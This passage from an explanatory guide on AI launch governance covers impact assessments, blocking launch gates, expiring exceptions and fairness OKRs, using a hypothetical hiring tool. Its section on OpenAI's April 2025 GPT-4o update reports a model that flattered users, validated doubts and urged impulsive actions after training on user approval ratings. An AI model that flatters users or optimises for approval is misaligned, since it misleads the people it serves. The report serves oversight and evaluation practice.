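*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) extended the idea by evaluating AI help with brainstorming both impacts and mitigations. The help made participants less anxious and sometimes improved the quality of their ideas. Teams wanted the AI to support their thinking without replacing their judgment, and at later stages they preferred it as a facilitator and expert rather than a peer. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a way to rank past incidents by how closely their technical, operational and user-facing features match a new product. This could address a weakness of Farsight, whose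 users rated its news reports relatively low, partly because many seemed irrelevant to their product.

### Templates and reports drafted by AI

Bogucka and colleagues developed their template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. It has sections for the use and the team, risks, mitigations, benefits, and governance, which includes how people can report a problem. The risks fall under the system's capabilities, people's interactions with it, and its wider effects on society. The researchers provide 32 statements for teams to respond to, so that they don't have to start from a blank page.

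To evaluate the template, the researchers had two people who had worked on a meeting app respond to its statements, then wrote the report from their answers. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared this report with a version in a generic format, rating each on 12 statements. They found the template's version broader and more complete, and rated both as easy to use. Apart from the benefits section, the two had largely the same content in a different arrangement, so the ratings mostly concern presentation. The readers did not have to fill in the template themselves, which is the step a busy team would struggle with.

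Bogucka and colleagues describe the eight readers, all practitioners, as new to the project, but the readers' reported ages, degrees and specialties almost exactly match those of eight people who had helped design the template. If these were the same people, they were partly judging their own work.

Six of the readers wanted software to fill in the report. Bogucka and colleagues point to a system they have since proposed, in which a language model adds risks, mitigations and benefits to what the team has provided and drafts a report for experts to review. This could save a lot of typing, but it would also make neglect harder to spot. A reviewer can tell from an empty field that nobody has thought about the question, but not if a language model has filled it with something plausible. A named owner who has to explain each entry is therefore even more important when AI writes the draft.

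### From a longer list to a safer product

Listing a possible harm protects an applicant only if the team takes it seriously, changes the design and confirms that the change works. Wang and colleagues measured only the harms people listed immediately after using the tool. Bogucka and colleagues measured readers' opinions of one report, and the checklist studies collected practitioners' experiences and expectations. None of these studies followed a product to release to see whether it harmed fewer people. Controlled experiments are rare in this field. Deng and colleagues found only two among the 161 studies they reviewed.

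Using a tool like Farsight is still reasonable, since it takes under half an hour and people can't prevent a harm they haven't thought of. But a company that reports how many harms its teams have listed is only measuring their activity. To learn whether the lists matter, the company would have to track what happened to each entry and count how many problems it caught before launch.

### What a weak assessment looks like

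A weak entry for the screening tool might read: "Risk: the model may be biased. Severity: medium. Mitigation: the team will monitor fairness. Owner: product team. Date: ongoing." Every field is filled in, but the entry is so general that it could equally describe a spelling checker. It doesn't mention career gaps, so nobody would think to build the 500 pairs of applications. It also makes no single person responsible and sets no deadline.

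Even a specific entry can be less useful if it is written late. According to Bogucka and colleagues, companies usually carry out impact assessments just before deployment, to comply with the law. If the screening team first wrote about career gaps in June, after the model was trained, it would be tempted to rate the harm as unlikely or to choose a mitigation that required no retraining, such as a paragraph in the user manual. The researchers also note that people may play down problems because they are afraid to report them.

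A reviewer can test an assessment by picking two or three entries and asking each owner how the entry changed the design. The owner of the file-import entry, for example, should be able to show the screen where applicants correct their details. If none of the entries changed the design, the team probably wrote the assessment to describe decisions it had already made, though the original design may have been unusually good.

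An assessment can also go out of date. One compliance expert told Bogucka and colleagues about a national system for estimating people's chances in the labor market. It became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic because nobody had foreseen such a change when describing its limitations. A hospital's hiring needs could shift just as suddenly, so the document should also include a date for the next review.

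### Missing training

Some teams write vague assessments because they don't know how to write better ones. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the necessary expertise. Many who wanted to use fairness software did not understand the difference between common measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity.

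The choice of fairness measure can decide whether the screening tool passes its test. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The tool passes 40 of the qualified men, 24 of the qualified women and nobody else. Disparate impact compares the pass rates of all applicants, which are 40 percent for men and 24 percent for women, a large gap. Equal opportunity compares only the qualified applicants, whose pass rates are both 80 percent, so there is no gap. Which measure is appropriate depends largely on who decided which applicants were qualified. If the labels come from employers who were prejudiced against mothers, rejecting qualified mothers will count as correct under equal opportunity.

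A team that can't follow this argument may write only "check fairness metrics" in the assessment. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues cite, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in their software without understanding what each meant, then picked some of them to claim that the model was fair.

Generative AI makes the choice of test harder. If the screening tool also wrote summaries of applicants, it might describe men as "decisive" and women as "helpful" even when their records were alike. Researchers call such stereotyping a representational harm. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models. They often couldn't use the publicly available tests for these harms, because some tests didn't measure what they needed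 to know and practical or institutional obstacles kept them from using suitable ones.

Training won't help much where a team sees no reason to apply it. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners. Sixteen said that product features took priority over fairness, and 11 had no fairness techniques in place. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) proposes using memorable stories to engage people who aren't already advocates of responsible AI. Farsight's suggestion about job applicants had a similar effect on some users, because it connected an abstract risk with a situation they could picture.

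### Missing data

Even a well-trained team may lack the data to say how likely a harm is, and a team without figures will tend to write "medium" in the likelihood field. Employers' records may not include an applicant's sex, ethnicity or disability, and Deng and colleagues report that limits on collecting such data also make it hard for companies to recruit people from marginalized groups for user research. European law may now permit some of this data collection, but the data would still have to be collected before a team could use it.

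A small sample can be almost as unhelpful as none. Suppose the screening tool passes 20 percent of men but none of the ten women with career gaps in the test data. Even if the tool treated these women exactly like the men, all ten would fail about one time in nine. With 100 such women, it would be practically impossible for all of them to fail by chance. The assessment should therefore state how many people from each group the test needs and who will find them. For the screening tool, the company might pay volunteers to submit real applications and answer questions about themselves.

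The 500 paired applications avoid part of the problem because the team can make them without knowing anyone's sex, by adding a two-year gap to existing applications. They will show whether the tool penalizes the gap, but not how many women it would turn away.

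## Setting launch conditions and deciding who can stop a release

Suppose the screening team runs its 500 paired applications two weeks before launch and finds that a two-year career gap lowers the average score by 3.1 points, above the two-point limit the team had set. The sales staff have promised the tool to three hospitals, and retraining the model would take five weeks. The rules of the launch gate determine whether a missed condition stops the release, how much is left to judgment, whose signature the team needs, and who can waive a condition. The company should have settled those rules long before anyone knew the result.

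### Advisory and blocking gates

At an advisory gate, reviewers give their opinion and the product manager decides whether to launch. GitLab's AI teams work roughly this way, since unresolved objections don't stop a release. The product manager usually knows best what harm a delay would do and what users would gain from the release. Reviewers can also be wrong, and product teams may invite them to meetings earlier if reviewers can't block a launch.

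A blocking gate stops any release that misses a launch condition. The main argument for such a gate is that a manager weighing the deadline against harm to applicants in the last two weeks before the release will tend to protect the deadline, because the consequences of missing it are certain and immediate, while the harm is only probable.

Blocking also changes what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond. Under GitLab's routine, the person in charge can ship once the review window closes, so a reviewer who is on vacation has in effect agreed. At a blocking gate, her absence delays the launch. This protects applicants but slows releases at a company with too few reviewers.

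A company can combine the two by blocking on a few conditions tied to serious harm and treating the rest as advice. For the screening tool, the gate might look like this:

| Launch condition | Evidence | If the tool falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A two-year career gap lowers scores by no more than 2 points on average | Results for 500 paired applications | The release stops |
| The software misses a license in no more than 2 of 200 oddly formatted files | Comparison with a person's reading | The release stops |
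| Rejected applicants can complain and get an answer from a person | A trial complaint, followed through to the answer | The release stops |
| The ranking makes sense to people who hire nurses | Written opinions from two nursing managers | The reviewer decides whether to stop it |
| Recruiters understand what the score means | Notes from trials with six recruiters | The product manager decides |

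The company can enforce the blocking conditions in software by configuring its release system to reject any version without a recorded approval. Otherwise, enforcement depends on a team under pressure remembering to get approval before release.

### Fixed thresholds and human judgment

The two-point limit is useful because the team set it before having a result to defend, and because anyone in the company can check whether the tool passed without relying on the reviewer's judgment.

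However, a threshold covers only the harms that someone thought to measure, and with a small sample the tool may pass or fail by chance. A team may also stop improving the tool at 1.9 points.

Judgment can catch problems that the tests don't cover. A nursing manager might notice that the tool ranks night-shift nurses strangely low, even though nobody had written a test for that. But she would have only an impression, while the product team would have figures. OpenAI faced this kind of conflict in April 2025 and relied on the figures.

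### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

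Before launching the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions about math, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff spent time talking with it, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured problems such as hallucination and deception, though more to track progress than to stop a release. The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version so that the company could compare their reactions with everyone else's.

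The fixed tests generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of their unease, then launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

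The A/B result was weak evidence on this point because people often like being agreed with. When OpenAI trained the update, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which made highly rated answers more likely. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also measure these ratings. When a company both trains and tests a model partly on users' approval, a good score is weak evidence that the model earned that approval honestly.

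By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

On May 2, four days after the rollback began, OpenAI announced plans to change its launch rules. It would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch and treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B tests looked good. It was also adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI did not specify who would approve a model's behavior or how much unease among testers would stop a launch.

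OpenAI's account does not include how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so readers can't judge from this one case how reliable the testers are. If testers dislike half of all updates, a company that always obeys them will release only half. The company could measure their reliability by having each tester write down, before every launch, whether they would delay it and why, then comparing these notes with what happened.

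An objection could also delay a release without deciding whether it ships. For example, if two testers object, the release might wait three days while someone turns their complaint into a test. For the GPT-4o update, a few dozen conversations in which the user was plainly wrong might have been enough for such a test.

### Who signs

The person who approves a release should understand the evidence and have the authority to stop it. Ideally, their bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. Few people meet all these conditions. The product manager knows the product best, but her company probably judges her on shipping it. A fairness specialist can interpret the test results but usually ranks too low to stop a launch. A senior executive could stop it but may see only a one-page summary.

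One solution is to split the sign-off between a specialist and an executive. The specialist signs that the evidence is sound and states which launch conditions the product meets, and the executive signs that the company accepts the remaining risk. Each signature should belong to one named person rather than a committee. This split prevents the executive from later claiming that the specialist approved the launch.

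### Minimum viable ethics

A central question in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is how much authority specialists have in practice. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Eighteen came from five companies with 80,000 to 300,000 employees, and eight from three companies with 300 to 3,000. The interviewees were mainly product or project managers, engineers and researchers.

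Companies with established ethics work had formal release procedures, especially for products that legal and policy staff had flagged as high-risk. Specific people reviewed and approved each stage. Participants said senior leaders read the documentation closely enough to point out data that might have been cherry-picked. Some of these procedures were optional at first, and one participant remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part before leaders made the review mandatory. Starting with optional reviews is sensible because reviewers can learn which questions are useful before they have the power to delay a release.

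A formal procedure did not guarantee much influence. At a company with well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, one applied scientist joined a major, high-priority project, learned that it would ship in three months, and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

Participants generally found it much easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed, because measuring does not interfere with a product team's other goals. One ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team considered the ability to answer them a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. The applied scientist estimated that product teams choose a "band-aid" nine times out of ten when responsible AI staff are not involved. One company hastily introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations,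 and the list broke other systems.

Participants at different companies also said that people inside the company already knew about some of the problems that dominated the news after a generative AI release, but the company had not made fixing them a priority. These problems would count as successes in a pre-launch catch rate, even though they reached the public.

Several participants thought their job was to supply good analysis and that product managers should make the final decision, so they did not want more power. One was the applied scientist who had three months to do their best. They were frustrated by the compromises but accepted that a model also had to be useful and affordable.

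Ethics staff had no authority of their own, so they relied on arguments that product teams already respected. Regulation was the most effective. If a single lawyer identifies something as a legal requirement, one participant said, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." Others presented ethics as product quality, since a chatbot that invents facts or insults people will lose customers. A public scandal also gave ethics staff more freedom to act for a while, and some of the fixes they made in a crisis grew into longer-term projects.

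Companies address ethical problems that break a law, affect many users or have already caused a scandal, while other problems tend to wait. Ahlawat and colleagues call this "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to release. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if there is no near-term legal risk and fairness would seriously hurt the product's results, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

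At the screening company, a lawyer might well insist on fixing the career-gap penalty because it could amount to sex discrimination. Winning support for a feature that tells applicants why they scored low would be harder. Some participants reported that work on explaining AI decisions lost resources once their teams began to focus on legal compliance.

The study presents one side of these disputes, because Ahlawat looked for people who worked on AI ethics, recruiting them through LinkedIn, personal contacts, online groups and referrals. The product managers who overruled them might remember the advice as impractical and too late. But many participants described the same lack of authority at companies of widely different sizes, and the scientist's story shows that this problem can persist even where a company has written good rules.

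The researchers recommend adding shared goals to the system product teams already use for their own goals, and giving ethics teams their own engineers. They also want laws with specific standards and real penalties, because laws that prescribe only a procedure let companies decide what to do about the results.

### Exceptions that expire

A gate needs a way to grant exceptions, if only because an urgent security fix can't wait for a fairness review. Some participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study negotiated a schedule that spread fixes over several releases. This is in effect an exception, and it's reasonable as long as someone checks that the later fixes happen.

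The screening team's 3.1 points would be a typical case. The person who grants the exception should rank above both the product manager and the reviewer, and should not share the team's sales target. If many managers can grant exceptions, a team will soon learn which of them is the easiest to persuade. The reviewer's opinion should go into the record unedited, although putting an objection in writing can carry a personal risk. A usable record might contain:

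- Condition missed: a two-year career gap lowers scores by 3.1 points; the limit is 2.
- Reason to launch anyway: three hospitals open new wards on June 1 and need staff.
- People at risk: applicants with career gaps, about 90 of the 600 expected for each post.
- Protection until the repair: a recruiter reads every application with a gap of a year or more.
- Decision: approved by the chief operating officer, with the reviewer's objection attached.
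- Expiry: July 15, when the ranking switches off unless a repeat test comes in at 2 points or less.

At two minutes per application, the protection takes a recruiter three hours per post. If neither the company nor the hospitals will pay for that time, the applicants bear the consequences of the exception.

Without the expiry date, 3.1 points would gradually become the new limit. Once the product is selling, the engineers move on, and the next team can cite the exception as a precedent. With an expiry date, the feature stops running unless someone acts to renew the exception. The company could require a more senior signature for a renewal than for the original exception, and could allow only one renewal.

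Shutting down a product is difficult once customers depend on it. A company that threatens to shut down the whole tool in the middle of a hospital's hiring round probably won't do it, and everyone involved knows that. A threat to switch off only the ranking is more credible because recruiters could still read the applications in the order they arrived.

### Meta's automated reviews

Human reviews take time, so a company with thousands of product changes has a reason to automate them. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) reported, citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. These included privacy reviews and "integrity" reviews, which cover issues such as violent content and falsehoods on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Until then, changes needed approval from risk assessors, nearly all of them human, before reaching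 billions of users.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risk areas and what the team must do about them. Before launching, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or on which the team wants more feedback, but the product team decides whether to involve them.

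Formally, a team must still meet the requirements before it launches. The larger change is that the team itself now signs off. A team that has misunderstood a risk can answer the questionnaire wrongly, receive the wrong requirements and then confirm in good faith that it has met them.

Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions. It said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it used human expertise for new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. It also pointed to its spending on privacy, which TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* put at more than $8 billion. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought that automation could reduce duplicated work and that a company needs more AI to get both speed and quality, but that such systems need human checks.

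There is a good case for automating some reviews. If ten reviewers handle 1,000 projects a year and software takes over the 900 simplest, each of the remaining 100 could get ten times as much attention. That assumes the company keeps all ten reviewers and the software selects the right 900. The second assumption is doubtful because, according to the documents NPR saw, Meta was considering automation in AI safety, risks to young people and integrity, which few people would call low-risk.

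Critics also objected to the incentives. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and aren't evaluated mainly on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected that launching faster with less scrutiny would create more harm. Another former employee called the change almost "self-defeating", because outsiders who scrutinize Meta's launches regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

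NPR published its report while Meta was still expanding the system, so it was too early to show whether more harmful changes reached users. Finding out would require Meta's audit results, including how many automated approvals a human reviewer would have refused.

Regulation influenced this case too. A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Meta to review products for privacy, according to current and former employees. Meta also announced internally that its European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms.

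### What six companies have promised the White House

In the United States, the newest commitments on internal checks are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but later reports name SpaceX instead of xAI.

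The accord contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

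The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, a news site, as saying the meeting "adds heft" to the nonbinding agreement. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

None of these dated commitments gives the internal team or the auditor the power to stop a release. A company could give them that power in its own standards, or it could follow some companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study and let specialists measure problems while product teams decide what to do about them. The board committee may be the most useful part, because directors can overrule any product manager. But a committee that meets once in January to review compliance is not set up to hear about a failed test before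 launch.

The White House says the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a serious concern with powerful models, but it has little to do with whether a hiring tool gives mothers lower scores. A company could meet every deadline and still have no fairness requirement for launch.

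These arrangements do not give the government the power to stop a release either. In June, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) described an executive order under which companies can voluntarily give national security agencies early access to the AI systems most capable of cyberattacks. The agencies cannot approve or block a launch. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". However, incident reports mostly help with the next release. The European Union's AI Act will go further by making testing mandatory for high-risk systems.

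### Signs that a gate does not work

The clearest warning sign is that the gate has never delayed a release. If each product had a 10 percent chance of missing a condition, the chance of 60 launches without a miss would be less than 1 in 500. Teams may know the conditions and fix problems before they reach the gate, but then the company should be able to produce earlier failed test results and the design changes that followed. If it has neither, its conditions are probably too easy or nobody is applying them.

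Routine exceptions are harder to see from outside. Suppose 50 products reach the gate in a year, 12 miss a condition and 11 of those get an exception. The company can truthfully report that every product it released either met its conditions or had formal approval, yet the gate stopped only one of the 12 products that missed a condition. For automated tests, Ahlawat and colleagues recommend counting how often a change exceeds a bias threshold and still gets approved. The company should also count renewed exceptions and any limits that a team relaxed after seeing its results. If the screening team's limit moves from two points to four in the week after the test, the tool will pass without appearing in the exception figures.

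One of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said that in the vast majority of cases product teams considered responsible AI only at the very end of development, so the participant had learned to suggest fixes that were still possible then. Another said that teams sometimes kept release dates secret, which made it hard for ethics staff to plan ahead. A company can check for late reviews by comparing the date of each product's first review with its launch date. If the typical gap is six days and retraining takes five weeks, reviewers can realistically get only a warning label or a list of blocked words, and they will learn to stop asking for anything else.

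## Writing team objectives for fairness and safety

A product team may first meet its reviewers six days before launch because it spent the quarter on the goals its managers set. If those goals were to add 40 employers and release a Spanish version, nobody had time in April to study career gaps. Writing fairness and safety into a team's OKRs helps the team justify spending staff time and money on this work while it can still change the product.

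### How company targets leave ethics out

The 25 interviews by Ali and colleagues show how ordinary goals crowd out work on fairness and safety. The researchers spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 and contacted more than 150 people. Four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The interviewees' employers had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of staff.

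These companies prioritized launches. Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money. When nobody had budgeted for relabeling a dataset or running a fairness test, ethics staff sometimes had to ask the product team to pay for the work. One former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical issue threatened a launch.

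The companies' North Star metrics, and the smaller metrics that teams derived from them, had the same effect. Some product teams assumed that any fairness work would make their models less accurate or cost them revenue. Dave (a pseudonym), a trust and safety worker, often encountered this fear but had not seen models get worse. Early on, someone had told him that getting the chief executive to adopt one North Star metric for ethics or fairness "would have just changed everything."

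An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that slowing users down would cost less than letting harm continue. He never saw any during his internship, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it. The burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to slow users down, so without data on harm, the company kept favoring engagement.

Ali and colleagues also warn that staff can spend time trying to measure something that may not be measurable instead of doing work that would probably help. This is a serious objection to putting fairness into OKRs. A company can partly address it by not requiring every key result to measure an outcome.

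### Four kinds of key result

| Kind | Example for the screening company | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity done | Finish the impact assessment by March 20 | Doing the work on time | Whether anyone found or fixed a problem |
| Share of products covered | Test nine of the company's ten products for bias | Reaching teams that would not volunteer | The quality of each test, and the importance of the missing product |
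| Measured outcome | Cut the career-gap penalty from 3.1 points to below 2 | Any change that reduces the penalty | Harms that nobody measures |
| Guardrail metric | Sign 40 employers while the penalty stays below 2 points | Growth that keeps a known harm within a limit | Improvement beyond the limit |

An activity is easy to verify and within the team's control, so it suits work whose results take months to appear. But people can complete one without thinking much about it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* describes participants whose employers required harm assessments and who often found them bureaucratic. Three of them, in the study's comparison group, generally listed only surface-level harms and routine mitigations, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" All three would have scored 1.0 on a key result that required only a finished assessment.

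Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had developed responsible AI training. One of the trainers distinguished a "process objective", which measures whether the team followed the procedure, from an "outcome objective", such as the number of mitigations the procedure produced. Counting mitigations is better than only checking that the team followed the procedure, but adding a paragraph to the user manual raises the count as much as retraining the model.

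Coverage figures can also mislead. Another trainer said a colleague had found that employees said they knew of the company's AI principles but could not name one. The company would have appeared successful if its target had been the share of staff who had heard of the principles. Counting the products tested also treats every product as equally important. Suppose the company's ten products affect a million people a year, and the screening tool affects 700,000 of them. Testing the other nine would cover 90 percent of the products but only 30 percent of the people.

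An objective that specifies a measurable outcome lets the team choose how to achieve it, and some outcomes can be measured before a model exists. *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) uses a group's representation rate, which is its number of records divided by the number for the largest group. If the screening tool's training data include 8,000 applicants without a career gap and 1,200 with one, the rate for applicants with a gap is 0.15. The team could aim to raise it to 0.5 before training starts. However, if the extra records come from employers who rejected returning parents, the model will only learn that prejudice more reliably.

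The same study included an exercise that closely resembles a goal with guardrails. Thirty-five healthcare workers had up to 30 minutes to generate artificial patient records to improve a dataset for predicting diabetes. They had to improve the representation of patient groups without reducing the model's accuracy or the quality of the data. Thirty-one improved representation and nobody reduced accuracy, but the average data quality score fell significantly.

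The score fell mainly because the patients' characteristics had become more strongly correlated. Bhattacharya and colleagues thought this might make the data more realistic, since high weight and high blood pressure often occur together in people with diabetes. A crossed guardrail can therefore be a false alarm. The screening company should decide in advance who investigates a crossed guardrail and whether sales continue in the meantime, because a sales team will be inclined to accept a reassuring explanation.

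### Choosing a measure and a limit

For the screening tool, a natural outcome to measure is the wrongful rejection rate, the percentage of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects. Comparing this rate between groups is a form of the equal opportunity test. The comparison comes close to measuring the harm that matters, but someone has to read applications, including rejected ones, to decide who was qualified. Comparing overall pass rates takes much less work, but a gap in them may only reflect a difference in qualifications.

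The paired applications also take little effort to run, but they measure only the effect of the career gap. A team might reasonably run the pairs every month, check pass rates every quarter and measure wrongful rejections once a year.

A different product would need different measures. According to Deng and colleagues, developers of recommender systems need to consider how the system distributes exposure and how its behavior changes over time. Lenders have to work with legal definitions of discrimination specific to lending and with limits on collecting demographic data. Chatbot makers worry about toxic replies and emotional manipulation, which standard fairness software hardly covers because it was designed for models that sort things into categories. A single company-wide fairness score would combine things that have little in common.

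Practical limits also affect the choice. A 2025 study by Smith and colleagues, cited in the review, reported that many fairness specialists had begun to find pragmatic ways around organizational barriers, but that unreasonable deadlines still held back their work. The review excludes companies' own case studies, such as a 2023 account of fairness work at LinkedIn, because they did not study practitioners empirically. It is therefore a better guide to practitioners' difficulties than to the formulas companies have adopted.

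A team should record why it chose each measure. In one field study in the review, a team's poor records of how it had selected its metrics led to confusion about what the results meant.

The team also needs a threshold, since nobody can plan a quarter's work around an instruction to be fair. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, the engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer and no legal standard. Interviewees hoped regulation would help with questions such as how much less accurate a model may be for one group if it still benefits everyone.

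Without a legal standard, the company has to choose a number and defend it. It can start by calculating how many people each percentage point affects. If 12,000 qualified applicants with career gaps go through the tool each year, each point represents 120 wrongful rejections. The company can also compare the tool with the manual screening it replaces. If recruiters working by hand wrongly reject 14 percent of these applicants and 9 percent of others, the gap is 5 points, so a limit of 3 points would require the tool to have a smaller gap than the recruiters.

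A named executive should approve the limit, using these calculations as one input and preferably after hearing from applicants, and should set a date for reconsidering it. The company should also report the two rates along with the gap. Rates of 10 and 12 percent differ by 2 points, as do rates of 1 and 3 percent, but in the second case one group's risk is three times the other's.

### Why 400 applicants cannot settle a 3-point limit

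Suppose the company adopts this key result: "The gap in wrongful rejections between two groups stays below 3 points." It examines 400 qualified applicants without a career gap and 400 with one. The tool wrongly rejected 40 applicants (10 percent) in the first group and 48 (12 percent) in the second. The difference is 2 points, so the team reports success. If the tool had wrongly rejected four more applicants with career gaps, the difference would have been 3 points and the team would have missed its target.

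The usual formula for the 95 percent margin of error on a difference between two percentages is:

margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, written as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95 percent of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. For this sample:

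margin = 1.96 × √[ (0.10 × 0.90)/400 + (0.12 × 0.88)/400 ] = 1.96 × 0.0221 = 0.043

The margin is 4.3 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from −2.3 to 6.3 points. The tool might slightly favor people with career gaps or penalize them by twice the limit. With this sample, the company can't tell whether it met its target.

To find the number of people it needs, the company can rearrange the formula for two groups of equal size:

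n = 1.96² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / margin²

For a margin of 1 point, or 0.01, this gives 3.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0001, or about 7,500 qualified applicants per group. A measured difference of 2 points would then have a range of 1 to 3 points, just enough to support the claim. But if the true difference is exactly 2 points, the measured difference will be higher about half the time, and its range will extend past the limit. To have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating success, the company would need more than 15,000 people per group.

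Samples of this size take a lot of work to collect. If a third of applicants are qualified, reviewers would have to read about 45,000 applications to find 7,500 qualified applicants in each group. At two minutes each, that is 1,500 hours, or roughly three people's work for a quarter. With 90 career-gap applicants per post, the company would also need data from 250 posts.

The team can save some effort by sampling the larger group more heavily. With 20,000 qualified applicants who have no career gap, it would need only about 4,900 who have one. Combining several quarters of data also helps if the model hasn't changed much in between.

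The paired test is far more precise because the two versions of each application are identical except for the gap, so differences between applicants cancel out. If the score changes have a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin for 500 pairs is 1.96 × 8/√500, or 0.7 points. The 3.1-point penalty the team found before launch would then imply a true penalty of roughly 2.4 to 3.8 points, which is above the 2-point limit. The company can reasonably base a quarterly target on this test while it gradually collects the data on wrongful rejections.

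For those, the key result should count as met if the whole range is below 3 points, missed if the whole range is above 3 points, and undecided otherwise. With 400 people per group, meeting the target would require a measured difference of about −1.3 points, so the tool would have to do better by people with career gaps than by everyone else. The company should also decide what happens after an undecided result, such as requiring a larger sample by a fixed date. Otherwise, a team could avoid failure indefinitely by keeping its samples small.

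Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company makes ten independent comparisons and the tool treats everyone equally, the chance that at least one difference will look statistically significant is still about 40 percent. If the result for one group is surprising, the team should repeat the test on new applicants before retraining the model.

### A bad OKR and a better one

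A poor OKR for the screening team might look like this:

Objective: Build the fairest hiring AI on the market.

- Complete the impact assessment.
- Train 90 percent of the team in responsible AI.
- Reduce bias by 20 percent.
- Keep the gap in wrongful rejections below 3 points, based on 400 applicants per group.

The team could achieve most of this without changing the tool. Nobody can check the objective without testing every competitor's product. The bias target has no metric or baseline, so the team can choose whichever number happens to fall. Chance may decide whether the team meets the last key result, even though it looks the most rigorous.

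Suppose the company launched the tool under the exception that expires on July 15. A better OKR for the third quarter would be:

Objective: Qualified people get through the screening tool whether or not they have taken a career break.

- By July 15, a two-year gap lowers the average score on 500 new pairs by less than 2 points, even at the upper end of the margin of error. The penalty was 3.1 points in May.
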